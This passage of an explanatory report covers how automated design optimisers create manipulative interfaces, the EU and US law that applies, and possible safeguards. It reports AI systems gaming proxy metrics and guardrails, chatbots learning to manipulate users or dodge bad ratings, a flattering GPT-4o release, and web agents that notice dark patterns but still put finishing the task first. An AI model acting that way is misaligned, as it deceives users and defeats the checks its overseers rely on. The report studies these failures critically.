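Interface tests mostly collect data about the lower levels, such as whether someone pressed the button or finished the lesson. Psychologists have questionnaires that measure autonomy both in using a single control and in life overall, so a company could collect both kinds of evidence. METUX has no method for weighing an improvement in the lesson against its harm to the rest of the user's evening, and Calvo and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is still emerging on whether such design methods lead to better products.

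The company may be able to keep the streak's encouragement to practise and still leave the learner free to stay at the party, by letting her set her own target of four days a week. But if she then opened the app on fewer days, an optimiser scored on daily use would reject the change.

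## What courts and regulators have decided

Most laws on manipulative design apply to the finished interface. A regulator can act against a six-screen cancellation process whether a person or an AI designed it, but has to find it first. Laws could also cover how interfaces are designed, for example by requiring companies to check what their optimisers produce or record which variants people saw. The EU does a little of this, mainly for the largest platforms.

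### European consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 requires EU member states to ban misleading and aggressive practices by any business that sells to consumers. The ban is broad enough to cover fake countdowns without mentioning software, and the directive treats onerous barriers to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice.

A company can break these rules by accident. UPC, a cable company in Hungary, gave a subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He relied on that date when he cancelled and ended up paying two providers at once. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a single error affecting one customer could be a misleading practice, even if the company didn't intend it. On that reasoning, a company can't excuse a misleading page by saying that a bandit algorithm showed it to only three people before dropping it.

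The directive protects users' money better than their time. It applies to influence on a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something or keep paying for it. According to *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, urging people to stay online longer than they intended doesn't directly count, so regulators have to argue each case on its facts. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission interpreted the term more broadly to include continuing to scroll, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

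### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

The exceptions narrow this rule considerably. An "online platform" is a service that publishes what its users supply, such as a social network or a marketplace, so the rule doesn't cover a streaming service that shows only its own catalogue or an ordinary online shop. The smallest companies are also exempt. Article 25 also excludes anything already covered by the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Consumer law therefore governs a false low-stock warning on a marketplace, and data protection law governs a misleading cookie banner.

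The DSA's rules for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, deal more directly with the process of optimisation. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing (Article 34), and reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the design (Article 35). Independent auditors check their compliance, and regulators can demand an explanation of how a platform tests its algorithms.

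The DSA Observatory (2026), which studies the EU's Digital Services Act and its enforcement, argues that the act doesn't directly address harmful engagement-driven design. A platform has to consider the risks of its design, but no article forbids it from maximising the time users spend on it.

Platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. An optimiser might never trigger that duty, because each change it makes can be too small to count as critical. Most of the automated changes at YouTube moved its metrics by less than 0.1%. The yearly assessment could still detect their combined effect if the company looks at the year's changes together.

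### TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breaks the DSA. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It said these features constantly reward users with new videos, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode".

Part of the Commission's complaint was that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok already holds that information and could use either measure as a guardrail metric. The Commission also found TikTok's existing protections too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the controls.

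In its preliminary findings, the European Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against the company, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

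In May 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into, among other things, whether Facebook and Instagram encourage behavioural addictions in children. It issued preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026. It is also examining addictive design at Snapchat, according to *Digital Fairness Act*, a news report for The Next Web (Stanciuc, 2026).

These cases rely on a duty that applies only to very large platforms. A language-learning app with five million European users could use the same notifications and optimiser without having to write a risk assessment under the DSA.

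### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Under Article 5, a company may not sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
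3. As a result, someone makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply to an optimiser that nobody told to manipulate, because it covers effects as well as aims. According to the act's preamble, the company need not have intended any harm. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as the therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

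Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. A real therapy chatbot that behaved like the one in that experiment would very probably meet it. A cancellation page that costs each subscriber £10 probably wouldn't, however much the company gains in total. The preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, and the article mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to argue that the page causes significant harm. The preamble also says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

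Unlike the other European rules, this ban applies to the software itself. A regulator that proved its case could stop the company from using the optimiser at all, rather than just ordering it to take down one page, which the software could then replace. However, the ban doesn't require companies to keep every variant, and the case would be hard to prove without them.

### The Digital Fairness Act

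On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation to replace the 2005 directive. It would turn 27 sets of national rules into one and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, personalisation and subscriptions. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change it.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A regulator would have to show only that a design was likely to have one of these effects. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore include the streaming services and shops that Article 25 does not cover.

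The company's own A/B tests could be useful evidence of that. If a new page doubles sign-ups, it has clearly changed what people do. The regulator would still have to show that the page did this by deceiving or manipulating them, since a shorter form can also double sign-ups.

The proposal also lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also mentions free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, but an optimiser would find new tricks faster than officials could list them, so the general ban matters more here than the list.

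Article 3(3) would settle the old argument over whether scrolling counts as a transactional decision, by stating that continuing to use a service is one. A company could then break consumer law by manipulating people into staying on its service, even if they never bought anything.

Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc reports that the duty would apply to features designed to encourage compulsive use and to those that a company could reasonably foresee having that effect. It therefore wouldn't help a company to say that software had added a streak without human instruction.

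Here is roughly how the proposal would change the position of some of the designs discussed earlier:

| Design | EU law now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| False low-stock warning | Illegal as misleading | Illegal in all circumstances |
| Six-screen cancellation page | Illegal if the barrier is onerous enough | Cancelling must work online in a few clicks |
| Autoplay | Very large platforms must assess the risks | Users can switch it off |
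| Language-learning streak | No specific rule | Users can switch it off |
| Discount only for people likely to leave | Usually legal | Illegal if likely to harm someone the company knows to be a child or vulnerable |
| Advert timed to low mood | Depends on the data and the harm | Illegal if the profiling uses health data |

The rule in the last row has a loophole. In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 doesn't contain one. It restricts only adverts that target children or use especially sensitive data, such as health data. A shop whose software had learned only that some people buy more at 1am could claim, perhaps correctly, that it had never used health data.

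Article 17 also relies on there being a distinct feature to switch off. Autoplay is easy to identify, but an app may be hard to stop using because of hundreds of small changes to the order of posts, the size of buttons and the timing of messages. None of these changes is "the addictive feature" on its own, and a switch that undid them all would in effect give people an older version of the app.

In *A fair digital future at risk*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains about systems that keep learning how to hold people's attention. The proposal would ban some of what such a system learns and let users turn off some of the rest, but it would not stop the system from learning.

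### Why the features would start switched on

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. According to an EDRi adviser in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), this option was rejected in the impact assessment partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

The concern about consumers has some merit. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and a default that turned off autoplay would be a small nuisance to them. People also tend to keep the default, so some who would have enjoyed autoplay would never find it.

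The concern about business models is less convincing. Turning features off by default would seriously disrupt a business only if many people left them off. Some would do so out of inertia, but the same inertia keeps the features on today, and the company profits from it.

Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design, test and profit from. She expects companies to make the choice tedious and people to blame the law, as with cookie banners. She also cites the Commission's public consultation, where 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted it to be opt-in. This figure is weak evidence about Europeans in general, since it covers only people who chose to respond and already wanted action.

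In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had asked for features that reward people for spending time or money to be off by default. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, had asked for the same default for addictive design generally in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The proposal does contain some protection against a repeat of the cookie banners. Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules. If an optimiser learned that fewer people switched off autoplay when the control was three menus deep, the company would be in breach for using that layout. The blacklist would also stop it from asking people again and again to turn autoplay back on. (Whether people would use an accessible switch is a separate matter.)

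Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that a feature could be manipulative enough to break Article 10 and still have the off switch that Article 17 requires. She wants the text to make clear that providing the switch is no defence, which seems sensible to settle before companies start relying on that defence.

### Objections from industry and from lawyers

Apple, Google and TikTok told the European Commission's consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations also call the current rules on dark patterns largely fit for purpose, and ask for better enforcement instead of new burdens on businesses that already comply.

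Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says this hasn't stopped it from spreading. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. We can't tell from this figure whether the rules or the regulators are at fault. But enforcing a blacklist takes much less work than proving case by case that a page is unfair, so anyone who wants better enforcement has a reason to support the proposed blacklist.

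CCIA, the technology companies' trade association, warns in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that the ban on repeated prompts could apply to reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. This is a good point, and an exception for security could deal with it.

CCIA also objects to the new definition of a vulnerable consumer, which includes people whose judgement is impaired by misfortune or circumstances. It fears that companies would have to monitor people closely to find out who was in distress. This concern is partly met by the articles on personalised adverts and prices, under which traders needn't process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal finds the definition too narrow, because the circumstances must be grave enough to impair someone's judgement. She thinks ordinary tiredness, loneliness or money trouble can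 also leave people open to pressure.

The complaint that the rules overlap is largely correct. Autoplay on a large video platform could come under the DSA's risk duties, Article 17 and a proposed law on children, and a different authority would enforce each.

Consumer-law scholars are more supportive of the proposal but want changes. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the clarification that continued use is a transactional decision. They call the act's title a misnomer because the act would also govern ordinary shops. For the same reason, they think the Commission should be able to update the whole blacklist, not just its digital part.

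None of these objections addresses who holds the evidence. BEUC had asked for the burden of proof to shift, so that once consumers pointed to possible misconduct, the business would have to show that it had complied. For automated optimisation, this might matter more than banning another design, because only the company can look up what it showed other users.

If Parliament and the member states took a year to agree, companies would then have 12 months to prepare, and the act would apply from about the end of 2028. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes 12 months as short for a law that would make businesses redesign so many interfaces.

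### The KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a law on children, in the autumn of 2026, shortly before it proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act depend on each other. The Digital Fairness Act leaves age checks to the KIDS Act but sets some rules for children itself. For example, it would ban paid loot boxes (random prizes in games) for under-18s and require games to keep in-game currencies switched off for children unless a parent approved. Both acts are only proposals, so for now the Commission's cases about children and addictive design rest on the DSA.

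### Two American verdicts

The United States has no general law against addictive design, so people have sued under older laws on negligence and unfair trading. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects websites from liability for what their users post. Lawyers have tried to get round this protection by blaming design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than the posts.

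A 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that the apps had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their products and in failing to warn of the dangers. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

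Both companies disputed the verdict. Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube was a streaming platform and not a social media site. A court upheld the verdict in June.

The sums are tiny for the companies. Meta, which took in about $201 billion in 2025, takes in $4.2 million in around 11 minutes. The verdict matters mainly because thousands of similar claims are pending. It is also consistent with the small average effects that researchers have found, because a jury decides what happened to one person, and a product that has little effect on most people can still greatly affect a few.

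In a negligence case, the jury has to decide whether the company was reasonably careful, so it can consider what the company wanted, measured and knew. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about old emails that set goals for increasing time spent in the app. A company that gave an optimiser the same goal, and never checked how the optimiser affected children, would find it hard to claim that it had been careful. But negligence law may also discourage companies from studying harm, because their research creates documents that lawyers can later use against them.

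A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's Unfair Practices Act. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the total means at least 75,000 violations. The case was mostly about child sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about safety, so it is weaker evidence of how courts would treat an optimiser. The state also claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, which was for a judge to decide. Such a claim could affect design more than damages do, because a judge can order a company to change its product.

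### California's law on addictive feeds

California has tried to regulate the software directly with SB 976, a law passed in 2024. It defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer or their device, with some exceptions. Platforms need a parent's consent to show a child such a feed, or to send a child notifications late at night or during school hours.

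NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argues that this violates the right to free speech. Newspapers choose which stories to print, and the government can't stop them from printing the ones their readers would like. NetChoice says choosing posts for a feed is the same kind of editing, and that children have a right to see the result.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, much as an editor does. It left open whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to how people behave online. A feed that demotes insults because the company disapproves of them looks like editing, but it is harder to say what opinion the company expresses when its software shows whatever will keep each person scrolling.

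A federal appeals court considered that distinction in September 2025. It refused to block most of SB 976 because whether a personalised feed counts as speech depends on how the particular algorithm works. It did block a rule that would have hidden the number of "likes" from children by default. The litigation has continued, with another ruling in August 2026.

If courts follow this reasoning, a company that wants free speech protection for its feed will have to show that the feed reflects its own judgement about what people should see. That would make it harder for the company to disown the results. Its claim to be exercising editorial judgement would also weaken as it left more of the selection to an optimiser.

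SB 976 is one of the few rules that apply to the optimisation process itself. A platform can break it by using a child's data to rank posts without permission, even if no one proves that the child was harmed or misled. But the law covers only feeds, so it would not apply to software that used the same data to decide which cancellation page to show a teenager.

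## Which safeguards could work

A company may have shown a manipulative page to thousands of people before a regulator sees it. Other safeguards can take effect sooner, but each depends on the company that profits from the page, the users who have to deal with it, or outsiders who see only part of what happened.

### Ethics review inside the company

A company is in the best position to stop a bad test because it knows about the test before anyone else does. After the emotion study, Facebook set up an internal review process, which its employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva described in 2016. A trained manager approves routine research and sends sensitive proposals to a group drawn from several departments. The system is practical because most proposals never reach the group.

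For an optimiser, it makes more sense to sort by screen than by study. In Chen and colleagues' audit, AI-written cancellation pages contained deceptive designs far more often than search panels did. A company could therefore let software redesign search panels freely, and have a person read every new cancellation, payment or consent page before release. Suppose the software writes 1,000 variants a week and 50 of them are for those risky screens. At five minutes each, the reading takes about four hours. (If every subscriber gets a different page, nobody can read them all, and the reviewer has to approve the building blocks instead.)

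A weakness of internal review is that the reviewer works for the company. Unless reviewers can block a launch, the company can go ahead despite their concerns, as OpenAI did when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o even though its expert testers were uneasy.

### A limit the optimiser can't trade away

Guardrail metrics work without a human reviewer, so they can keep up with the software. But a large enough gain on the main metric can outweigh a guardrail penalty, as it did for the six-screen page in the cancellation example.

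The alternative is constrained optimisation, which means raising one quantity while keeping another within a fixed limit. For each page v, let K(v) be the number of subscribers it keeps out of every 100 who see it, and U(v) the number it keeps who still wanted to leave. The instruction is then:

maximise K(v) subject to U(v) ≤ 5

The six screens keep 45 people, but 35 of them wanted to leave. That exceeds the limit, so the optimiser has to reject that page however many people it keeps. The discount offer keeps 20 people, five of whom wanted to leave, and the one-click page keeps ten, two of whom wanted to leave. Both are within the limit, so the optimiser selects the discount offer because it keeps more people. If the limit were four, it would have to choose the one-click page.

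The company no longer has to guess how many willing customers are worth one trapped customer, but it does have to choose a limit on how many can be trapped. The optimiser will treat any number up to that limit as acceptable. If a million subscribers open the cancellation page each year, a limit of five in 100 would allow 50,000 of them to be trapped.

An average can also hide who those people are. Suppose a tenth of subscribers are over 75, and all five people kept against their wishes come from that tenth. Half the older subscribers who see the page are then stuck, but the page still passes. To prevent this, the company has to apply the limit to each group separately, which requires knowing who is in each.

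The discount's figure may also reflect luck, because it comes from only 100 people. A page that really traps 10% of people has about a 6% chance of trapping five or fewer in a sample that small, so an optimiser that tried 200 such pages would find about a dozen that seemed to comply. The company should therefore test the winner again on new people before releasing it. If the winner's true rate were 4%, the company would need to test roughly 1,000 new people to be reasonably confident that the page was under the limit.

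### How a guardrail goes wrong

Nobody can observe directly how many people wanted to leave. The most straightforward way to find out is a survey of regret, which asks people some weeks later whether they meant to do what they did. Surveys are slow, though, and those who are most fed up may not reply. A company might prefer a number it already has, such as how many people try to cancel again within a month. Here is how that could turn out (the last column is invented, like the rest of the example):

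| Cancellation page | Kept | Still wanted to leave | Tried to cancel again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Discount offer | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Six screens | 45 | 35 | 3 |

If the company sets its limit of five on the last column, all three pages pass and the optimiser picks the one with six screens. That page passes because the first attempt was so unpleasant that few people try again, even though the guardrail was meant to catch such unpleasantness.

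By trying enough pages, the optimiser can find one that improves the proxy but not the real quantity, without understanding any of this. Other guardrails can fail in the same way, since refund requests fall when the refund link is hard to find, and complaints fall when the complaint form is long. Even the survey could mislead if the optimiser controlled its timing, because the software might learn to send it on the day a subscriber received a free month.

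The company can make this harder by keeping the survey out of the optimiser's control and by tracking a second measure that never enters the score. It could, for instance, phone a few hundred randomly chosen customers every quarter. If the calls reveal problems that the guardrail misses, the optimiser has probably found a way to satisfy the guardrail without protecting customers.

A company can also restrict what goes on the page. Ordinary code can click through every variant before release and reject any that takes more than two clicks to cancel, or that shows a price missing from the price list or a countdown without a real deadline. These checks need no survey, and they are more dependable than instructing the language model not to manipulate users, which made no clear difference in Chen and colleagues' follow-up. But fixed rules stop only the tricks somebody has thought of. A page that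 lets people cancel in two clicks can still frighten them about losing their playlists, and Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned a new way to avoid bad ratings when a filter removed the old one.

### Testing on simulated users first

Companies can protect customers from some experiments by testing designs on simulated users first. If a company tries 100 designs this way and sends only the best 20 to live tests, the other 80 never reach a customer. Anyone who objects mainly to using customers as research subjects should welcome that.

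Simulation does nothing to stop a company from releasing a manipulative design that performs best. Systems such as Shopify's predict what customers will do, so an accurate one would predict that the six-screen page will keep more subscribers and recommend it. A more accurate simulator would recommend it more reliably, and a faster one would let the company search through more pages, where it might find similar designs.

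Simulated users would be more useful if the company gave each of them the goal of cancelling and recorded how long it took. The company would learn more from the number of clicks than from the success rate, because software may finish a process that a tired person would abandon.

### Consent, off switches and defaults

Asking users for consent to experiments, and letting them refuse, protects them from being tested on but not from the resulting design. Someone who opts out of experiments on a streaming service avoids the trial versions of its cancellation process, but if a six-screen version wins the test, she gets it along with everyone else.

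An off switch applies to the result because it removes the feature itself. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require such switches. According to 张's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026), the requirement would cover notifications unrelated to the user's own activity.

In experiments, time limits have reduced people's use by very different amounts. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' study, which adults set for themselves and usually couldn't override on the spot, cut use by 16%. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes, which they could get past by entering a passcode. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024.

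The groups differed in age and motivation, so the passcode probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, calls self-imposed limits that users can't skip the "gold standard" of this kind of control. *Understanding online choices preferences and welfare*, a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes prompts and self-control tools as promising if they are well designed and appear at the right time. However, according to European Business Review, a European Parliament draft report found that time limits hadn't reduced use and that they shift the burden to individuals. These conclusions are compatible if the limits in question were easy to dismiss. But companies design these tools themselves, and a company that earns more the longer people use its product has little reason to design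 them well.

Cookie banners show the risk of letting a company design a choice when it profits from the answer. European law requires freely given consent to most tracking. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British websites that used the most popular consent tools and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements based on that law. In their field experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

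EDRi blames the interface for this, not the idea of consent. It argues that companies that supply consent banners should be held responsible for manipulative templates, since one bad template can spread to thousands of sites. It also argues that websites should have to obey a signal sent by the user's browser, so that a person can refuse once instead of hundreds of times. Such a signal would work particularly well as a safeguard against manipulation by AI optimisers, because a website can't run tests on a refusal screen that it doesn't control. A browser or phone could send a "no autoplay" signal in the same way.

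Safer defaults protect people who never open the settings. A 2023 European Parliament press release, *New EU rules needed to make digital platforms less addictive*, lists some defaults that members wanted, including notifications turned off, feeds in chronological order, and warnings or automatic locks after a set time.

If a safer default turns a feature off, an optimiser scored on engagement would test ways of persuading people to turn it back on. Safer defaults therefore work best alongside a ban on repeated requests, like the one in the proposed act.

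### Can an AI agent resist on a person's behalf?

Some people now avoid the interface by having an AI agent buy tickets or cancel subscriptions. Agents don't get bored, so they should cope well with a process that deters people only by being long. But other manipulative designs work fairly well on agents, at least those of 2025.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built four imitation websites: a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. They could switch on or off 14 dark patterns, such as a warranty automatically added to the basket. Six agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro then carried out ordinary tasks, like buying the best-reviewed water bottle. A single dark pattern on a site worked on the agents 41% of the time.

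The agents that were best at their tasks were the most vulnerable. One likely reason is that an agent must get as far as the checkout to be tricked into buying an unwanted warranty there. Letting the agents see the page as well as read its code made most of them more susceptible. Warnings helped somewhat. The most effective kind gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick and reduced susceptibility by around 32% on average, which would lower it from 41% to about 28% if the reduction is relative. But this kind of warning requires the user to know which trick is coming, and a user who knows that could probably avoid it herself.

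Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, investigated why agents fail. They exposed six agents to 16 types of dark pattern and had most of the agents write down a reason before each action, which helps to distinguish an agent that misses the manipulation from one that notices it and carries on. Agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they recognised it, they put finishing the task first. One agent, told to subscribe to a content creator, also agreed to personalised advertising because it took the tick box to be a required step.

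Tang and colleagues then had people supervise an agent that they could interrupt. Together, the person and the agent avoided more of the dark patterns, but supervising was mentally tiring and narrowed people's attention, and some dark patterns still worked. Having to supervise an agent also removes much of the reason for using one.

Companies have released much more capable agents since then. These may be harder to fool, but the pattern in Ersoy and colleagues' results is a reason not to assume so. Optimisers will also adapt to agents. If a third of a shop's visitors are agents, a bandit algorithm will keep whichever page sells most to that mix of visitors, even if that page influences the agents and just looks odd to people.

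### Records that outsiders can inspect

Outsiders have no stake in the metric, but they can't see the experiments. EDRi proposes to change this by making companies keep logs of their designs and experiments, assess the effects of designs that influence behaviour, and give authorities access to their A/B tests. Like BEUC, it wants companies to bear the burden of proof.

Lawyers in the cases against Amazon and Meta could use internal documents, but only because those documents happened to exist. A company with an automated optimiser may have no emails about a page's design, because nobody discussed it. Requiring companies to keep logs would supply the missing evidence and stop them from protecting themselves by writing nothing down.

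A useful log would have to contain each variant as users saw it, how many saw it, the metric and guardrails, the results, and the name of whoever approved the release. Storage would be a small problem, since saving a separate 100-kilobyte page for each of a million daily visitors would take 100 gigabytes a day. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a record of what each person saw and why is itself a file on that person. Keeping every variant but only a random, anonymous sample of the records of who received each one would reduce the risk.

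EDRi also wants to put A/B tests that optimise engagement or spending on a "grey list", so that the law would presume they were unfair until the company justified them. That seems too broad, because it would cover harmless tests, such as one of a shorter checkout form, which raises spending. A company that had to justify thousands of these tests would soon give the same explanation each time. If companies logged every test but had to justify only those on riskier screens, regulators would have less to read and would learn more from it.

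### Automated audits

Regulators can also use software to check websites from the outside. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested this approach on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Californian law lets people ask these companies what data they hold on them. An agent built on GPT-5 visited each site, followed the steps for making such a request, stopped before submitting it, and recorded which of eight dark patterns it found.

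Human annotators had already labelled 100 of the sites. On those, the agent's judgements about whether a pattern was present were correct 86.7% of the time. When it reported a dark pattern, it was right in 88% of cases, and it found 74% of those that were there. Its performance varied a lot by type:

| Dark pattern | Share the agent found |
|---|---|
| Distracting visual elements | 100% |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 90.9% |
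| Instructions scattered over several pages | 72.7% |
| Hidden information | 40.5% |

The agent was good at spotting what was on a single screen and worse at noticing what was missing or spread around. A six-screen cancellation page would be fairly easy for it to spot, and a missing disclosure much harder. With definitions alone its accuracy was 70.8%, and most of the improvement came from adding worked examples. Sun and colleagues drew some of those examples from the same 100 sites, so the agent might do less well on other sites. The human labels used to judge it were also a little uncertain, because the two annotators agreed only moderately until they had discussed their first 20 sites.

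The agent completed the process on 81% of all the sites. Its software had reported more successes because it sometimes counted a half-explored form as finished. Security barriers such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, caused about a quarter of the failures. Sun and colleagues chose not to disguise their agent to get past them. A company could therefore avoid an audit by adding a CAPTCHA, unless the law gave auditors access.

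On the 356 sites without human labels, the agent reported unreasonable barriers, such as demands for government ID, in 48.6% of the requests it could follow to the end. Human annotators could not check hundreds of sites every month as cheaply, so even an imperfect agent is a good way to choose which sites to investigate first.

An optimiser is harder to audit than a fixed website, because an auditor sees only the variant served on each visit. If 5% of visitors get a manipulative page, an auditor needs 59 visits for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the page manipulates by hiding information, which this agent catches about 40% of the time, the number rises to roughly 147, assuming that each visit gives the agent a fresh chance. If the optimiser shows the page only to subscribers who have previously given up on cancelling, an auditor with a new account will never see it. The company's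 log, however, would list the page and the number of people who got it.
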